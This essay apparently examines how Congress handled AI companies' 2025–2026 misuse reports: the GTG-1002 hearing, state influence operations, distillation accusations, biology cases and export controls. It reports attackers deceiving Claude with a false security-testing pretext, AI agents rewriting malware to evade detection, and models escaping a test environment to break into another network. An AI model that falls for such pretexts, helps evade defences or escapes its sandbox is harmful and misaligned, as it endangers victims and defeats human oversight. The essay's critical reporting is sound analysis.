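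None of the eight members who asked questions challenged Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent, according to the transcript from the House Committee on Homeland Security. Brecheen repeated the figure, and Ogles remarked on "the percentage, if you will, that AI was leveraged". Nobody asked what Anthropic had counted, although Graham's written and spoken versions differed. The members also didn't ask why the company had kept its indicators of compromise from the public, which security researchers had been complaining about for a month.

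Part of the reason is that the hearing covered AI, quantum computing and the cloud, and members also asked about immigration, data centres and the Texas power grid. Several admitted that they were out of their depth. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, asked whether the hackers might still be "sleeping inside the program", and Graham explained that nobody had infiltrated Anthropic.

The other witnesses added a little evidence. Hansen said Google had found hackers using malicious software that uses a language model during an attack to rewrite its own code or create new functions. He said in his spoken statement that they were "deploying" it, but wrote in his written one that they were "experimenting" with it. Coates cited a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network, and 82 percent of its findings were valid. Both make Anthropic's account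 more plausible, but neither is evidence of what happened in September. Coates relied on Anthropic's report for information about the campaign itself.

### Two weeks

Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice the attack. Graham replied that the hackers had hidden their location behind a private network, split the work into pieces that looked harmless one at a time, and told Claude it was doing ethical security testing.

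Magaziner thought the last of these should have been easy to catch. He said that asking a model to find weaknesses in a system should set off "an instant flag". But legitimate security staff ask for the same thing every day, so flagging every such request would mostly catch them. An attack is harder to detect when the work is split up, because the evidence then lies in the pattern across many accounts. In his written statement, Graham said Anthropic had improved its automated detection and was building prototypes of systems to give earlier warning of autonomous attacks. He did not say how quickly the company would now catch a similar group.

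Magaziner then asked what regulation would guarantee adequate safeguards in commercial AI products. Murphy had raised the same question in November, and this exchange was the closest the hearing came to addressing it. Hansen replied by describing Google's security framework, which companies can choose to adopt. Magaziner's time ran out before Graham answered.

### An attack on whom?

Magaziner called the campaign the first known AI-powered cyberattack "against our country". Ogles called it "an intentional attack to undermine the United States of America". Coates said in a written statement that the targets were "across the United States".

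Anthropic had not identified the victims as American. Its report said the targets were in "multiple countries", and Graham's written statement said the systems belonged to "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may well be American, since the targets included large technology firms, so the members may have been right about American victims. But Anthropic has not published a count by country, and Graham did not correct anyone. An answer to the senators' third question would have helped to settle the matter.

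Members of both parties built on the description. Republicans used the campaign mainly as proof of the threat from China. Brecheen called China "our most significant cyber threat actor", and Ogles called it the threat to the West and the developing world. Garbarino had already said on television that the country should use AI in its defences too.

Democrats used the same evidence to criticize the president. Trump had recently agreed to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China. Magaziner asked whether any witness or colleague would defend the decision, and nobody did. Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, called it "extremely shocking". Thanedar also wanted to renew the 2015 information-sharing act for ten years. The act, which was due to expire on 30 January, gives companies privacy and liability protection when they share data about cyber threats. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior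 Democrat, complained in his written statement that CISA had lost hundreds of staff that year.

Hansen and Coates both supported renewing the act. Renewal would not have addressed the security researchers' complaint, however, because the act encourages companies to share information but does not require them to publish anything.

### What Anthropic asked for

Graham made four main requests. He wanted Congress to "codify" and expand the testing done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models under voluntary agreements. He wanted stronger channels for AI companies and the government to share threat intelligence. He wanted defenders to have access to models, and the government to identify which infrastructure most needed protection. He also wanted the United States to keep its lead in computing power by restricting exports of advanced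 chips to China.

Of these proposals, the campaign best supports sharing intelligence, because the group spread its work over many accounts and could have moved to another company's model after Anthropic banned its accounts. It supports testing less well. A test before release can show that a model can hack, but Graham's team was already testing for that, and the hackers succeeded by deceiving the model and avoiding detection.

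He credited export controls on chips with helping to keep American models ahead of China's, which in his view was why the hackers had used Claude. Because they had to use an American company's model, he argued, the company could see them, stop them and tell the government. He warned of what would happen if China had equally good models: "We simply won't see the attacks coming."

This argument has some merit, since Anthropic caught the group and could not have monitored a model running on Chinese servers. But it caught them only after some intrusions had succeeded, and Graham also wrote that many existing models "could soon" carry out such an attack. If so, export controls might delay the loss of this advantage, but not for long. Brecheen similarly said that hackers would find other ways to get the technology.

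### Does the capture charge fit?

In March 2026, after leaving the AI post, Sacks explained his charge of regulatory capture on a podcast. He said Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which companies would need Washington's approval to release new models or to sell AI chips anywhere in the world, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site. He conceded that Anthropic's motive might be ideology rather than a wish to keep out competitors.

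Graham's testimony fits the charge only in part. He asked for export controls, which do require permission to sell chips, but only against China. He described model testing under voluntary agreements, which he said helped Anthropic release its products faster. He also recommended "light-touch" transparency standards for the largest developers, which Anthropic had proposed in July, before the campaign. Rules limited to those developers would put little burden on startups. But "codify" is vague, and a law that began with voluntary testing could later make it compulsory.

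LeCun's version, about open models, is harder to dismiss. Graham did not ask Congress to restrict open models, but his case for chip controls rests on the value of a company being able to monitor its users and cut them off, which no company can do when people run a model on their own machines. A legislator persuaded by this argument would have a reason to distrust open models, and that would benefit Anthropic because it sells access to closed ones.

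Sacks came to judge Anthropic's evidence separately from its policy positions. He defended the company's claims about Claude Mythos when it announced the model, which it withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. According to SC Media, he said "it just makes sense" that models which get better at coding also get better at finding bugs. In August he again accused Amodei of regulatory capture, Fortune (2026) reported.

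### What followed

No one presented a concrete legislative proposal at the hearing, LaCasse reported in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. Members of both parties were still working out how to regulate such threats, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025). Ogles closed by proposing a working group of outside experts and members of both parties that would report back to Congress. He said promises to share information were "all platitudes" without real conversations.

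Much of the discussion that followed was private. Garbarino hosted roundtables with technology executives. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave his committee's staff separate classified briefings on their new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). At another briefing that month, members saw how models stripped of their safeguards could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing. Ogles said afterwards that Congress was "light years behind". August Pfluger, a Texas Republican who was on the full committee in December but took no part in the hearing, called the demonstration "very scary" and said AI needed guardrails. Seeing it live seems to have moved them towards regulation in a way that the written report had not.

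On 13 May Graham returned to lead a closed briefing for the committee, with a live demonstration of Mythos. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Ogles missed it because of his schedule but told reporters he planned a public hearing. One person who attended said that members of both parties had focused on keeping America's lead in computing power, so Anthropic's argument about chips evidently still influenced them. Companies can disclose more in closed briefings, and this one may have given members the details missing from the November report, but outsiders cannot check what members heard.

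The requests for information sharing and help for defenders were still under discussion that spring. Also on 13 May, in a letter released by Representative Latta's office (2026), a group of House members asked ONCD to bring government and industry together to handle the large number of software flaws that AI was finding, and to give trusted defenders wider access to the tools. Cairncross did speak publicly about AI that September, telling a conference that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", CyberScoop reported.

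CAISI's testing expanded without being written into law. In a written answer after the December hearing, Anthropic was still asking Congress to authorize the centre permanently. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) reports that the leading companies had agreed by June 2026 to let CAISI test their models. Graham had offered the voluntary agreements to Congress as something to build on. Sacks reportedly persuaded Trump to shelve a draft executive order on testing models before release by arguing that the companies' cooperation made it unnecessary.

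## The misuse reports of 2026 and Washington's response

AI companies kept publishing misuse reports in the first half of 2026, while Congress held closed briefings on new models. Besides hacking and propaganda, the reports now covered weapons design, biological research and the copying of the companies' models, and some included more information that outsiders could check.

### A Chinese operator and several models

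One case in OpenAI's report of 25 February involved a ChatGPT account whose user OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

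Other status reports described "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government, with 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere. According to one, the province's teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download. OpenAI could not confirm this. If it is true, a refusal or ban by one company achieves less than it seems to, because operators can do the sensitive work on a model that nobody monitors and use ChatGPT as an editor.

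Investigators could test some of the user's claims against the public internet, which helps because people who write status reports for their superiors have reason to exaggerate. The user named an unusual Japanese hashtag, and OpenAI found it on several platforms from late October, next to memes attacking Takaichi. The user also described faking the death of a dissident, Jie Lijian, with an obituary and pictures of a gravestone, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a hoax in 2023. These matches make it likely that the user knew the operations from the inside, but they don't confirm the number of staff.

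Most of the posts got little attention. By the user's own count, one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3 percent) drew over 300 shares or comments. The claims about direct intimidation are more worrying, because a threat can work without a wide audience. One was that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident. OpenAI had no way to check this claim.

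### Data centres and fake journalists

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described a network, probably Chinese, that campaigned against new data centres in the United States with comments and images blaming them for rising electricity prices. OpenAI called the underlying debate legitimate, but it has a stake in the outcome because it needs data centres for its own models. Opponents of data centres could fairly worry that such a report will be used against them, even though who ran the accounts has no bearing on whether the complaint about prices is right.

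In August OpenAI reported a Russian operation that was built around a website of copied academic work and reached small audiences. On 8 October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a larger one. Russian operators had apparently controlled a research platform, the Social Research Center, through a fake persona. They aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The centre's local employees seem not to have known whom they worked for, and they wrote much of its published research themselves, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also to fake leaked documents.

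OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The highest rating OpenAI gave in 2025 was Category 4.

The same report covered an Iranian operation that used seven invented Western journalists and became more active after the US-Iran war began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Real news outlets published nearly 100 of its articles, CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026) reported.

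OpenAI checked the operators' boasts and found that stories placed in established media appeared to have reached more people than fake social media accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In another Russian case, described in the February report, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Getting someone with an audience to carry the text seems to matter more than being able to produce it easily.

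### 832 banned accounts

In June, Anthropic tried to go beyond individual cases. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They selected these from a larger set of banned accounts, whose size they did not give, keeping only those with enough detail to match against the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, so the sample was not random. They summarised each account's activity and counted the techniques in the summaries, which gave 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques, with a median of 16 techniques per account.

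They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second.

That rise could mean that hackers were using Claude for more dangerous work, or that Anthropic had become better at catching dangerous users. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. The selection rule could also matter if investigators keep fuller records of serious cases. Because the score counts potential harm, it measures how concerning a case was, not how much damage was done.

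Like the earlier misuse reports, the study covers only people the company caught, so it cannot show how common misuse is. Yet one of its key findings is that the number of people using AI for hacking is growing. It does not give the number of accounts for each half of the year, and even those counts would not be enough to show growth overall.

The data are more useful for learning what the hackers who got caught wanted. About 69 percent had Claude help them develop tools, mostly malware, and only 6.5 percent used it to move through a network they had already entered. GTG-1002, which got the maximum score of 100, used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts did, but it stood out for how far it had automated the work.

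### Seven areas of harm

Anthropic published the 154-page *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) on 10 September, according to *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026). The report covers hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Anthropic wrote that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found, so they don't show how common misuse is.

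The reported cases vary widely. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which it used Claude to pose as over 4,700 people and talk to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. A small team of freelancers with ties to a Russian university worked on software that would let a drone choose and attack targets without a person's approval. A researcher with links to Chinese military institutions built a program for planning attacks on air defences and, midway through the project, changed its default targets to sites in Taiwan.

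The longest hacking case concerns a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. It stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and email from at least eight organisations. The group used AI at every stage, though people still chose the targets. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it.

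The public evidence for this case is stronger than it was for GTG-1002. Anthropic published indicators of compromise and named the malware, which it had not done in November 2025. Microsoft had also described one of the group's methods in July, which supports Anthropic's account of the method but not of Claude's part in it. Anthropic was more careful about attribution than before. It called its findings "consistent with" public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, and cited a Russian-speaking operator and the choice of targets.

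Anthropic concluded from its hacking cases that skill no longer separates state hackers from everyone else. Its best example is a lone French-speaking activist who got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. That is a striking result for one person, but a few hand-picked cases can show only that such results are possible. Anthropic also wrote that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique, yet it described the activist's main way in as "previously undocumented". It may have meant a new flaw of a familiar kind.

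### The accusations of distillation

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, mostly through networks of fraudulent accounts. It gave totals for five of them, but over periods of different lengths, so the daily averages below are easier to compare. I calculated them assuming that "May to July" means all 92 days.

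| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic also wrote that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. In this way, one customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese army, sent surveillance data about a person in Chengdu to Anthropic, an American company.

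The other two companies are SenseTime and MiniMax. The case against MiniMax is more circumstantial than the one against SenseTime. Anthropic wrote that MiniMax owns a shell company that sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and inferred that the shell company exists to collect the models' answers. That is plausible, but a reseller might sell only those models because customers want them.

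Anthropic is well placed to count requests to its own servers, but outsiders have much less evidence about who sent them, and even less about how much the rival models improved. Anthropic said its own research showed that fewer exchanges than these could bring significant gains, but it did not include the results. It also competes with the companies it accused. However, its argument goes beyond its own losses, because it also says a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

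Earlier that week, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI had similarly accused Chinese AI companies of "systematic" distillation in a joint advisory, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. The advisory makes the general charge more credible, but it may not be fully independent, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

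### Medicine or weapons

The biology cases got the most alarming headlines and have the weakest evidence of bad intent. Anthropic described five sets of users whose work could support biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic wrote that it did "not assert that they intended harm". It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying people who may be innocent could endanger them. That is a good reason, but without those details these cases are the hardest for others to check.

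In the first case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered a virus in ways that might help vaccine research or make the virus more dangerous. Investigators were also worried because the researchers, who appeared to be civilians, planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform that the researchers used, but the platform's operator returned within days.

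In another case, a bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Filters on the stronger models had confined the work to weaker ones. Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical. A third user had a stronger model draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the project aimed to weaken a virus. The last two cases, which involved toxins and had largely medical aims, were also mostly unblocked. Anthropic banned those accounts for using Claude from countries where it does not offer service, a violation it could establish without deciding what the research was for.

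Anthropic argued that a filter cannot determine the purpose of a request, because a drug developer and a weapons programme can ask for the same thing. It noted that many scientists in the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme had believed their work was basic or defensive research. If so, even a user's honest answer would not establish what the work was for. Anthropic concluded that companies should offer the strongest biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution they have verified. The cases support this conclusion reasonably well, but they don't show that anyone was building a weapon.

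Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company wrote that the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat, but headlines about AI "misused to develop biological weapons" left this out.

### Outside checks and the share sale

Anthropic does not appear to have had outsiders review the whole report before release, though some outsiders contributed to individual cases. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped off Anthropic about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic also shared findings with other AI companies and with governments, but this does not show that the recipients tested them.

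Combs reported in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* that one X user complained Anthropic was saying "more stuff that cannot be verified" and the media were repeating it without asking questions. The complaint is fair for the biology cases and much of the distillation section, but it is too sweeping for the hacking cases with published indicators and for propaganda that anyone can look up.

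The timing also invited suspicion. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, had announced his resignation two days earlier over what he saw as a reckless race to superintelligence, according to ABC13 Houston's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). A company in that position benefits from looking vigilant. Anthropic said it had a responsibility to disclose misuse, and that the cases would help other developers and governments recognise the same patterns. It could have had both motives. But the report also includes details that are unflattering to Anthropic, such as the banned operator's quick return and Claude's failure to break character when users of the dating apps disclosed serious illness.

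### The response in Washington

No letter, hearing or official statement responding directly to the September report has come to light. OpenAI's October report does not seem to have prompted one either, although OpenAI said it had shared both cases with the authorities. By contrast, Hassan and Ernst wrote to the White House within three weeks of the GTG-1002 disclosure.

Coverage of the September report quoted Senator Bernie Sanders, who wrote that Congress "must stand up to the Big Tech oligarchs", but his statement was about AI in general and did not mention the report. Fortune (2026) reported that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had already introduced a bill in February that would make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders and customers.

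Distillation got more attention, though Congress had taken it up before September. In June the House Select Committee on China held a hearing on economic espionage against AI companies (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). On 20 November that committee and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models. The committees found that much of China's apparent progress depended on abilities extracted from American models, and recommended penalizing those responsible.

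This is close to what Anthropic had alleged, but the committees had begun their inquiry in April, and their foreword cites the agencies' advisory, not Anthropic's report. They also consulted leading AI developers and received classified briefings, and may well have learned of Anthropic's evidence that way. If so, publishing it made little difference.

### Stronger action on other disclosures

Announcements of what new models could do had a greater effect. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, House members held briefings and wrote to ONCD on 13 May about the software flaws AI was finding. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited an undisclosed national security concern, "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding", according to a senators' letter published by Senator Mark Warner's office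 in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Many security professionals thought the concern ill-founded, and Senator Angus King suspected that the administration's hostility to Anthropic played a part, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*. House members of both parties also demanded an explanation, as Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*.

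The companies' admissions about their own models led to the toughest questions. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's network. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed for about three months. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked Anthropic for the logs on 10 August and received a reply without them. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and set a deadline of 15 September. Anthropic had assured him that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incidents, which Casar called "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" without the logs. Outsiders also cannot evaluate much of what is in the misuse reports without the logs behind them, but no member of Congress appears to have asked for those.

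The export controls were the strongest official action because they took two products off the market, while Casar could only make requests. The government imposed them because of what hackers might do with the models. In September Anthropic reported that, apart from one distillation case, it had found no misuse of models in either one's class. The misuse it had caught involved older models and accounts it had already banned, so officials had less to order it to do.
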